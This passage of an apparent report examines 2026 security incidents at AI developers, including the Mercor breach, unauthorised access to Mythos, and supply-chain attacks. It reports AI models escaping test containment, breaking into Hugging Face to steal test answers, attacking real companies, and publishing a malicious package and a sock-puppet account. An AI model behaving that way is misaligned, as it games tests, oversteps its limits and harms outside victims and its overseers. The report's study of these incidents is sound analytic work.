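| OpenAI | Investigated without pausing projects | Still a customer |
| Anthropic | Made no public comment | Still a customer |
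| Google | Was reportedly assessing the breach | Still a customer |

The Next Web also listed Anthropic among the companies investigating, so Anthropic's silence doesn't mean it did nothing. Any of the three companies that stayed with Mercor could have demanded better security or stopped sending it their most sensitive work, without telling the public.

Meta later said it had ended its relationship with Mercor as part of the security review that followed the breach, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is better evidence than most security announcements offer, because Meta gave a reason and had already acted. But leaving was probably easier for Meta than for the others. It had invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor, in June 2025, so it already had another supplier and a commercial reason to prefer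 it.

OpenAI had responded much faster to the same investment than it did to the Mercor breach. Within days of Meta's deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). However, Scale had provided only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI said it had already been reducing that work, so the quick response is weak evidence that OpenAI feared a rival's stake in a supplier more than a breach at one.

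The two threats also call for different decisions. A competitor with a stake in a supplier might learn something new from every future project, so leaving the supplier removes the danger. Leaving after a breach protects only later work, not what the hackers already took, and a supplier that has just brought in outside investigators may be safer than its replacement.

Mercor claimed in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Unless Meta increased its work before leaving, Mercor presumably did not count it as a frontier lab. Mercor's growth makes the claim believable for the other labs. The market-research firm Sacra estimated that Mercor's annualised revenue, before paying its experts, rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion by the end of October. In July the company was discussing an investment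 that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

Bindley (2026), in *USA*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that people had filed at least seven class actions against Mercor by 22 April over the exposure and handling of contractors' data. Mercor denies the allegations. Such suits press suppliers to protect identity documents and interview recordings more than customers' training methods. Pressure to protect those methods has to come from the customers, and three of the four kept buying from Mercor.

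### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

The information stolen from Mercor reportedly helped a group of outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose existence Anthropic had accidentally revealed in March. Anthropic announced in April that it would give the model only to a limited number of companies, so they could find and repair flaws in their software. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

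One of the users who gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked as a contractor for the company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting. The group combined the contractor's access with information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, and guessed where the new model was. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they guessed its web address.

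A company that hosts a model gives it an address where other software can send questions. If these addresses follow a pattern, someone who knows the old ones may be able to predict the next. The server can also check whether the user has permission to use that model, so guessing the address should not be enough. Either this check was missing or the contractor's account passed it, and Anthropic has not said which.

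Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through one vendor's environment, but it did not confirm Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the company said it had no evidence the incident extended beyond the vendor's system. Nobody has publicly named the vendor. If Bloomberg's account is correct, a detail as small as a naming habit helped the group get in, which makes Mercor's assurance that its breach had a very limited effect on customers less comforting.

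The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. Access alone can still do harm, because a criminal looking for flaws in a bank's software may need only the model's answers. Someone with access could also save those answers for distillation. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it had used the model regularly and could still reach it when the story appeared. Anthropic had therefore either failed to notice the group or not yet shut it out.

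Limits on copying weights would not have helped here, because the model's answers went out through a channel meant for them. The relevant controls are separate permissions for each person and model, and an alert when an account starts using something outside its normal work. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 approved companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the forum group had got in.

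Anthropic does not appear to have announced any change in how it gives vendors access. It may well have changed the address and reviewed its contractors' permissions, since both would be quick, but this is a guess.

### OpenAI's unfinished repairs

OpenAI suffered two attacks through outside software in six weeks, and it published an unusually candid explanation of why the second succeeded.

The first incident came through Axios, a free software library for sending requests over the internet, unrelated to the news site. On 31 March, the day Anthropic leaked its source code, hackers published a malicious version. The Hacker News (2026) attributed the attack to the North Korean group UNC1069. An automated process at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version while preparing the company's Mac applications.

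That process had access to a signing certificate, which a Mac uses to confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole it could disguise malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order of the steps in the process. It replaced the certificate anyway and planned to revoke the old one on 8 May.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) identifies two faults in the process. The company had relied on a label that can be moved from one version of a piece of software to another, instead of naming one exact version. It had also set no minimum age for new software, so the process would accept a version published minutes earlier.

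Requiring a minimum age for software releases is a simple defence against this kind of attack because others often discover malicious software quickly. The altered versions of LiteLLM stayed online for about 40 minutes, so a company that refused releases less than a day old would not have installed them. However, the rule also delays security fixes by a day unless someone makes an exception, and it does not stop malware that goes undetected for longer than the waiting period.

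OpenAI began to apply minimum ages for new packages more widely, add software that checks where they come from, and better protect the credentials used in its automated processes. It had not finished by 11 May, when TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in how TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites, published its software. The group released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and more than 170 packages from various publishers were compromised that day, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*.

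The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices and, through them, some of the company's internal code repositories. OpenAI said the attackers took a limited amount of credential material and no other information or code. It found no sign that they had used the credentials or reached customer data. But the repositories contained signing certificates for its Mac, Windows and phone applications, so OpenAI had to replace its Mac certificate for the second time in two months. This came days after the date it had set for revoking the Mac certificate exposed in March.

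OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had accelerated its new controls because of the Axios incident and was introducing them in phases. When the TanStack attack came 41 days later, the two employees' devices still "did not have the updated configurations that would have prevented the download", according to the company.

This is one of the best-documented links between an incident and a security change at any AI developer. OpenAI named the incident as its reason, and the new controls closed the route the attackers had used. The word "accelerated" suggests that OpenAI had already planned some of the controls, so the first attack may have affected their timing more than their content. OpenAI was responding to its own incident, so the case doesn't show that developers also learn from attacks on their competitors.

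It is hard to judge whether 41 days was too long, because OpenAI has not said how many devices it had to update or how many it had finished. It could perhaps have started by sending everyone the settings that enforce a minimum age, since these are much easier to distribute than a new system for checking software. But the attack reached only two devices at a large company, and the unfinished programme may have protected others.

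### What Mistral confirmed and what the hackers claimed

The same attack reached Mistral through a supplier's compromised software, which put malware on one developer's device. This led to the release of altered versions of Mistral's own software kits, which customers use to connect their programs to its models. Mistral removed each set about three hours after it appeared. The versions on npm could not run their malicious code because a file was missing, but one on PyPI, a similar service for the Python programming language, stole credentials from Linux computers.

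Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) told customers how to find the altered package versions and which credentials to replace. The company said its investigation had found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and closed it on 14 May, two days after publishing the notice. The notice did not cover changes to Mistral's own defences.

In a separate statement, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code-management system. It said the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. The two statements are consistent only if "infrastructure" excludes the code-management system. Mistral didn't say how much code the attackers took or what it was for.

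TeamPCP said it had taken about 450 repositories, totaling five gigabytes, and offered them for $25,000. It said it would sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. The files supposedly included software for training, testing and running models, and material on future projects.

Nobody independent has verified TeamPCP's claim to be selling Mistral AI repositories. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that dozens of repository names in the advertisement looked consistent with a real engineering company. The names make it more likely that the group had seen something genuine, but they are much easier to obtain than the repositories' contents. Hackers selling files also have a reason to exaggerate what they took, and their victim has a reason to minimise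 it.

Even if true, the claim describes a loss of code and methods. Five gigabytes across 450 repositories averages about 11 megabytes each, a plausible size for software. Mistral's miqu model, which a customer's employee leaked in 2024, would take up about 44 gigabytes in compressed form. The advertised files therefore could not contain a model of that size, though a much smaller one would fit. The low price suggests that the sellers wanted a quick deal or did not know what they had, but it is weak evidence of the code's value.

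The group then gave away the self-spreading program used in the campaign and, with a cybercrime forum, offered a $1,000 prize for using it to compromise free software, according to The Hacker News. This made further attacks more likely, and developers that had escaped in May could no longer assume that only one skilled group would target them.

### What shared suppliers change

Before 2026, most known losses at AI developers had a single victim, so studying rivals' reactions meant comparing a company that had lost something with companies that had not. The Mercor breach and the TanStack attack each reached several developers at once. These companies are easier to compare because they faced the same hackers at the same time and had much the same public information.

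The developers' different responses are poor evidence that one took security more seriously than another, because their situations differed. Meta may have had more sensitive work at Mercor than Google did, or less trouble replacing the company. OpenAI had to replace signing certificates because they were in the repositories that the malware reached, while Mistral had to withdraw software that it had sent to customers.

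Shared suppliers also make it hard to tell a victim's repair from a rival's response. If OpenAI and Google both tightened their rules for data suppliers after the Mercor breach, each would have been dealing with a possible loss of its own, not just learning from another company's. A developer that did not use Mercor but changed its rules anyway would be clearer evidence of a rival's response, but none has come forward.

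News of these attacks spread much faster than news of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, which the company kept from the public for more than a year. LiteLLM, Mistral and OpenAI all published technical details within about two weeks of the attacks on them. They had little choice, because their users needed to know what was wrong in order to remove malicious packages or update applications. Any competitor could read the notices and check its own computers for the same software. The public didn't need to do anything in response to the Mythos incident, and Anthropic has disclosed much less about it.

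Even with better information, a developer can't repair LiteLLM's release process or monitor Mercor's network, but it can choose which software to install, delay new versions and limit what a contractor can reach. Developers can also put other companies at risk. OpenAI disclosed in mid-2026 that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

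A large customer has some power over a supplier that wants its business. Meta used that power by leaving, and the companies that stayed could have made their next contracts depend on independent security tests. Mercor says it now has such tests, though it has not said whether any customer asked for them. A developer that uses free software like LiteLLM often has no contract it could threaten to end. It can pay for a more protected version, help the maintainers improve their security, or write its own replacement, though a replacement would have new flaws and fewer outsiders looking for them.

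## How an incident at one developer can change security at another

A theft at one AI developer can improve security at another only if the second company learns of the theft, finds out how the thief did it, sees that it has the same weakness, and decides that the fix is worth making.

In earlier incidents, this chain broke at different points. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion secret for more than a year, so its rivals had no public news to act on. After the NovelAI theft, nobody explained how the intruder got in. The cause of the LLaMA leak was obvious, but OpenAI and Google did not have the same weakness. The indictment in the Ding case described a method that could also have worked on rivals' employee laptops. Any rival that still did nothing had presumably either blocked that method already or decided that stricter monitoring would cost too much.

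The victim usually decides how much anyone hears of a theft, unless customers have to remove malicious software or prosecutors file charges in public.

A rival has to do its own work to recognise that it shares a weakness, but it doesn't always need a detailed account of the attack. It can start from vague news by asking whether anything similar could have happened to it and searching its own records.

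Companies sometimes copy each other's security without an incident prompting them. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki et al., 2026) cites research on Finnish security managers who chose products by copying others. An AI developer that read about OpenAI's fingerprint scanners in 2025 might have installed some just because OpenAI had, and outsiders could easily have mistaken this for a reaction to DeepSeek.

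### When a control is worth its cost

A company that considers only its own money should buy a security control when:

cut in the yearly probability of theft × the company's own loss from a theft > yearly cost of the control

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a control halves the risk of theft and costs $15 million a year, and a theft would cost the company $1 billion. If the company estimates its yearly risk of theft at 2 per cent, the control would cut that to 1 per cent. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million a year, which is less than the control costs, so the company doesn't buy the control.

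Then a similar company suffers a breach, and the first company raises its estimate of its own risk to 4 per cent. The control would now cut the risk by two percentage points, which is worth $20 million a year, so the company buys it. The company's decision changed because its estimate of the risk rose, even though the control's price and effectiveness stayed the same.

A theft may also harm other people, such as the victims of criminals who use a stolen model. If those victims lose $4 billion, the total loss is $5 billion. The control is then worth $50 million a year even at a risk of 2 per cent, so for society it was worth buying before the rival's breach.

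With these figures, the control pays for itself once the risk reaches 3 per cent if only the company's loss counts, or 0.6 per cent if everyone's does. A company that counts only its own loss would therefore buy the control after a rival's breach only if the breach pushed its estimate of the risk past 3 per cent. If the estimate doubled from 1 per cent to 2, the company still wouldn't buy it.

A company can reasonably double its estimate of its own yearly risk of a breach after one breach at a similar developer. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that developers like itself are well protected, each with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that they are badly protected, each with a risk of 6 per cent. Its overall estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6, or 2 per cent. A breach at one of these developers is six times as likely if they are badly protected, so the odds of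 good protection fall from 4:1 to 4:6, which is a 40 per cent chance. The new estimate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6, or 4 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the two companies have much the same defences. If the thief exploited a program that the second company doesn't use, the breach reveals little about that company's risk, and its estimate should stay near 2 per cent. A company that can't find out how the thief got in doesn't know how far to raise its estimate.

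An incident can also affect the other factors in a developer's decision about security. If the victim publishes its fix, other developers can adopt it at lower cost. If the thief cannot use what he took, theft looks less harmful to them. A theft may even make other developers slightly safer, because a competitor that has stolen one good model has less reason to steal another.

Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2002 model by Gordon and Loeb, in which a company's best level of security spending is limited and may fall far short of full protection. They also cite Anderson, who argued in 2001 that companies tend to spend too little on security when incidents harm others.

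The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows the probability of theft at a frontier developer. Two competent security chiefs could put the same company's risk at 0.5 per cent and 5 per cent, and would then reach opposite conclusions using the rule. The cost of a control is also hard to estimate, because much of it may be lost research time.

### How companies in other industries react

Researchers in accounting and information systems have studied how companies react to breaches at other companies in the same industry. Most of this work covers companies listed on US stock exchanges, which have to publish a good deal about their internal controls.

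Musaib Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, examined whether companies that had not suffered a breach improved their controls after a peer was breached. Ashraf measured this by counting "material weaknesses", which are flaws serious enough that a significant error could get into a company's accounts unnoticed. After breaches at their peers, companies had fewer material weaknesses overall and fewer in IT, and were more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

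The analysis controlled for unobserved differences between companies, including ones that change over time, so its result is less likely to be a coincidence. Ashraf concluded that regulators could reduce risk across the market by helping to get incidents disclosed.

This is the most direct evidence that companies learn from breaches elsewhere, but it applies only loosely to AI developers. Material weaknesses concern the systems behind a company's accounts, and a developer with faultless accounting controls could still fail to stop a researcher from taking model weights. The companies in Ashraf's study could also learn of their peers' breaches, while AI developers have often heard nothing about incidents at their rivals. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an average across many ordinary companies is a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

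Companies may disclose less about their security after a peer's breach, even if they tighten it. In *The Influences of Public and Institutional Pressure on Firms' Cybersecurity Disclosures*, D'Arcy and Basoglu (2022) looked for cybersecurity information in the 8-K reports of listed companies that had breaches between 2005 and 2018. Companies file these reports within days of an important event. Breaches at peers seemed to lead to fewer cybersecurity disclosures, except when the company also suffered an attack from outside.

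The companies Ashraf studied could have been improving their controls while saying less about them. If AI developers do the same, there would be little public evidence of it even when they tightened security after a leak or theft at a rival.

Studies of investors suggest that a breach gives competitors conflicting incentives. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* (Jeong, Lee and Lim, 2019) covers 118 breaches and 98 announcements of security spending from 2010 to 2017. It found that a breach at one company tended to benefit its competitors on the stock market, so they might feel little urgency to tighten their own security. But investors can also become wary of a whole industry, a possibility Kelton and Pennington investigated in research described in NC State University's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts*. That would give competitors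 a reason to show that they are better protected.

Companies sometimes respond to a breach at another company with precautions that don't improve security. According to *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, companies in the same industry and area as a victim built up their cash reserves, which help a company survive an attack but not prevent one.

Even companies that suffer a breach often react modestly. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared job advertisements from companies before and after a breach with those from companies that had not had one. A breach made a company two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs, with the largest effect three months after the announcement. It had a similar effect on advertisements for lawyers and public relations staff. Companies whose breaches attracted a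 lot of news coverage and online searches shifted toward security staff. A competitor's breach would probably affect a company's hiring even less than its own.

Hajizada and colleagues compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar-sized organisations in the same industries that had not reported one. They counted how many of four core types of security product, such as firewalls and login-management tools, each organisation used.

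| Group | Core types used in 2018 | Core types used in 2022 | All twelve types, 2018 | All twelve types, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 4.31 |
| Not attacked | 1.41 | 1.37 | 2.01 | 3.59 |

The organisations that escaped attack did not use more of the core types, which is some evidence against the idea that companies learn from attacks on others, though Hajizada and colleagues did not design the study to test it. These organisations did adopt more types of product overall. Some of that increase could have been a reaction to attacks on others, but the method can't separate such a reaction from the general growth in security spending.

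Companies can also learn from each other's incidents through an outsider that works for several of them, such as an auditor. Liu (2025), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, found that auditors learn from a breach at one client, and that clients become less likely to suffer breaches when their auditors improve their tests of IT controls. According to *Fortifying the nonbreached*, auditors who have seen a client suffer a breach report more material weaknesses at their other clients. This makes Ashraf's measure harder to interpret, because the number of reported weaknesses depends on how thoroughly the auditor checks as well as on how good the controls are.

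AI developers also use some of the same outside companies, including cloud providers and firms that test models for dangerous abilities. These companies can warn one customer about a problem they found at another without the public hearing of it. In 2026, a mistake involving one of the testing firms affected several developers.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The clearest public case of one developer reacting to another's incident followed a containment failure rather than a theft from a developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

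Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had got into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws. For the test, it had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests and turned off the filters that normally block such requests.

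The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal server that fetched it for them. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database.

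OpenAI said in 2024 that its research systems blocked all outgoing connections except approved ones. The models in this test escaped through an approved connection. A human intruder who found the same flaw might have stolen files that way, possibly including model weights.

OpenAI responded with strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". In a later technical report, it described tighter network and access protections across its research systems, regular automated security tests and better monitoring. Some of these measures would also make theft harder, but they were repairs OpenAI made after its own incident.

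In August, OpenAI also halted some internal work on its unreleased Astra model and added isolated test environments, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, so it might have taken these steps even if Hugging Face had not been attacked.

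### The search at Anthropic

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, which it gave as the reason for the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review and had identified three incidents by the end of the second day.

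The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the last, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding the company was real.

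Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an Israeli company that ran the tests with it. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything before the review.

This is strong evidence that a rival responded, because Anthropic acted within days, named OpenAI's incident as its reason and finished the search. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, but Anthropic found that Claude had used a connection that should not have been there. Anthropic could find this different weakness without knowing exactly how OpenAI's models had escaped, because it was looking for any run in which a model had reached the internet.

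Details of the incident came out slowly. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller explanation from OpenAI. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a detailed account, which ran to 23 pages according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gave a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference in early August. By then Anthropic had already published its findings.

The review probably took little effort as well. Anthropic generally stores records of its tests, so it could search them without building anything new. The stoppage would have delayed some research by a few days, a much smaller burden than rebuilding a data centre or cutting hundreds of people off from the weights. Under the cost rule, even a small rise in the estimated risk would have justified it.

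The evidence for lasting changes is weaker. Anthropic announced plans to expand its monitoring of test records, improve its tools for investigating them and check its contractors more rigorously. In a follow-up assessment, it tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company called concerning.

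The changes would also do little to protect Anthropic's own secrets. The tests ran on separate machines without access to its sensitive systems, so disconnecting those machines from the internet would not stop an intruder or an employee from copying model weights.

### Meta, Google and the shared contractor

Meta and Google had similar incidents, but neither has publicly said that OpenAI's disclosure led it to look for them. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a log of such cases, collected the companies' statements and the press reports.

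| Developer | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Announcement on 30 July |
| Meta | Broke into one company | A spokesperson confirmed it on 5 August, after a report by The Information |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |

Google had known about the incidents since July. It said they did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had not harmed the companies and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Even if that is a fair account of the harm, other developers could have learned from the mistake in the test environment. Google may have searched its records in July because of OpenAI's announcement, as Anthropic did, and then kept the results to itself.

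Another possible explanation is that Meta or Google learned of its own incident from Irregular, though neither has said so. Irregular was involved in both companies' tests too, and in a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in August. In OpenAI's case, as in one of Anthropic's, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular started its own investigation. It could then have warned its other customers directly.

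Some coverage overstated the role of the contractor, Irregular. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026), citing CNBC, included the Hugging Face intrusion among the incidents that involved Irregular, but OpenAI described that test as internal.

News of an incident doesn't always change what others do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests from 25 to 28 July, just after OpenAI's announcement, and deliberately gave the models internet access. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into someone else's software project and created a second account to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. AISI may have judged beforehand that realistic tests needed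 internet access, but it still didn't contain the agents well enough, even after what had happened at OpenAI.

These incidents were easier to learn from than a theft for several reasons. Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own reasons to publish, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret. Victims of a containment failure can also sue the developer or complain to politicians, so the developer has to pay for more of the harm it causes. By contrast, a developer's rivals may benefit when its secrets are stolen. Members of Congress were already promoting an AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after the Hugging Face intrusion, which would require companies to be able to shut down their models.

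An ordinary theft would therefore not have given the developers the same reasons to check their tests. Anthropic's review shows that a frontier developer can react to a rival's incident within two days, but it is much weaker evidence that one would spend years and large sums guarding its weights because a rival's had been stolen.

### Sharing information about distillation

Frontier developers also exchange some warnings directly, mainly about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of these campaigns with other developers. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI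 confirmed that it was taking part.

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, so a developer looking only at its own customers could easily miss them. In a hypothetical case, a competitor opens 1,000 accounts at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and pays for them all with the same set of cards. If OpenAI identifies 200 of the accounts on its service and shares the card details in a form that protects ordinary customers, Anthropic and Google can search for matching accounts. They learn about the attempt and how to detect it at the same time, without waiting for a news report or a court case.

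The warning becomes less useful as the competitor adapts, for instance by buying new cards or going through a reseller. Competition law is another obstacle, because rival companies have to be careful about what they tell one another. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty about these rules was limiting what the developers shared.

OpenAI's confirmation makes it fairly certain that the exchange exists, but there are no public figures on how many accounts it has helped to close. Each of the three developers could have joined because of attacks on its own models, so it is hard to call the exchange a response to a rival's incident.

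Distillation is also unusually easy for competitors to discuss. A developer can describe suspicious accounts without admitting to much of a failure, since anyone who sells access to a good model can expect them. But a developer that warned the others about a theft would have to describe a weakness in its own security to companies that compete for its customers and staff.

The Forum has a formal way to pass on such warnings. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and dangerous abilities in their models. No member has publicly described changing its own security because of a warning it received under that agreement about a theft or an intrusion.

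## What rivals promised on security, when, and what they carried out

Since July 2023 the main AI developers have repeatedly promised to protect their model weights, first to the US government and then in their own safety frameworks. Most of these promises have a date and a stated reason, so readers can check whether a leak or theft prompted any of them. No frontier developer appears to have cited an incident at a rival as the reason for a security promise in its framework.

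### Incidents and promises in date order

| Date | Incident | Promise or upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | LLaMA leaks; OpenAI tells its staff about the intrusion | |
| July 2023 | | Seven developers make promises to the White House; Anthropic proposes two-person control |
| September 2023 | | Anthropic's first scaling policy |
| December 2023 | | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework |
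| January–March 2024 | Mistral's miqu leaks; US prosecutors charge Linwei Ding | |
| May 2024 | | Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework |
| July 2024 | The public learns of the OpenAI intrusion | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic lists its planned controls for more dangerous models |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; OpenAI suspects distillation | |
| February 2025 | | Google DeepMind adds security levels; Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks |
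| April–June 2025 | | OpenAI revises its framework and adds controls; Anthropic activates ASL-3 |
| January–February 2026 | A jury convicts Ding | Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy |
| March–May 2026 | Anthropic's publishing errors; attacks through Mercor, LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack | Google DeepMind raises its security level |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | OpenAI tightens its research systems |

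Four companies published safety frameworks in February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. A deadline they had agreed to in May 2024 explains the timing better than DeepSeek's release of R1 a few weeks earlier. At a summit in Seoul, they were among 16 companies that promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

No similar cluster of security promises from rivals followed the July 2024 news that a hacker had got into OpenAI. The next came three months later, when Anthropic listed controls for a level of protection it had defined in 2023.

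### The promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary promises to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following year. The third promise covered model weights. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a "robust insider threat detection program", and store the weights in an environment secure enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

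That last phrase could describe what happened to LLaMA, and the rule on access would have stopped Meta from sending weights to a list of outside academics. However, the promise covers only unreleased weights, so it did not conflict with Llama 2, which Meta had published three days before signing. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* discussed Meta's promise alongside the leak and the later open releases.

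The promises were also narrow. In July they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Read literally, neither version covered a model a company was already selling, even though its weights were still secret.

OpenAI signed about three months after telling its staff about the intrusion. The third promise, on security, covers neither research methods nor staff forums like the one the hacker had read, so the officials who drafted it probably did not have the intrusion in mind. In a separate promise, companies agreed to work toward sharing information about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards. That promise did not cover thefts, so OpenAI could keep the intrusion secret from its rivals without breaking the agreement.

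### Anthropic's two-person rule and ASL-3

A few days after the White House announcement, Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* (2023) went further and recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in building or running a frontier model. Nobody would have permanent access to the most important systems. An employee would have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic justified the proposal by saying that future models could upset the balance of power between states, and it mentioned no incident.

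Anthropic also suggested that governments require such measures of any AI company that sold to them. A 2021 US executive order had set similar requirements for ordinary software, and Anthropic said software companies then spent heavily on secure development to keep their federal contracts.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it was already introducing two-party control, which it has called feasible even for small companies. In May 2025, it reported a working, automated version for model weights that also requires a physical security key. The control took up to 22 months to reach this form, though an earlier version may have existed.

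Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models and are separate from RAND's security levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

ASL-3 was the first big test of this promise. It applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic activated it in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls. Besides two-party control, they included software that lets staff computers run only approved programs, extra review of changes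 to sensitive code, and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

In May 2025, Anthropic's limit on outgoing data was still preliminary. The company expected it to become strict enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. Work on the limit had already forced Anthropic to map how data left its systems, which helped it detect attacks.

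Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, by which time DeepSeek had released R1. But Anthropic had chosen most of the controls earlier. In October 2024 it published a list of measures and said that many were already in place. They included requiring several people to approve access to weights, allowing only approved software, checking outside packages and using decoy weights to expose intruders. The limit on outgoing data was not on the list. RAND had recommended such a limit in May 2024, and is a likelier source for the idea than DeepSeek.

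Anthropic said it tightened security because of the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons, and Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The company added that it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model to be safer than feared. This suggests that the change was not a response to thefts, since a reassuring biology test would be little reason to relax protections against thieves.

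### The insiders ASL-3 leaves out

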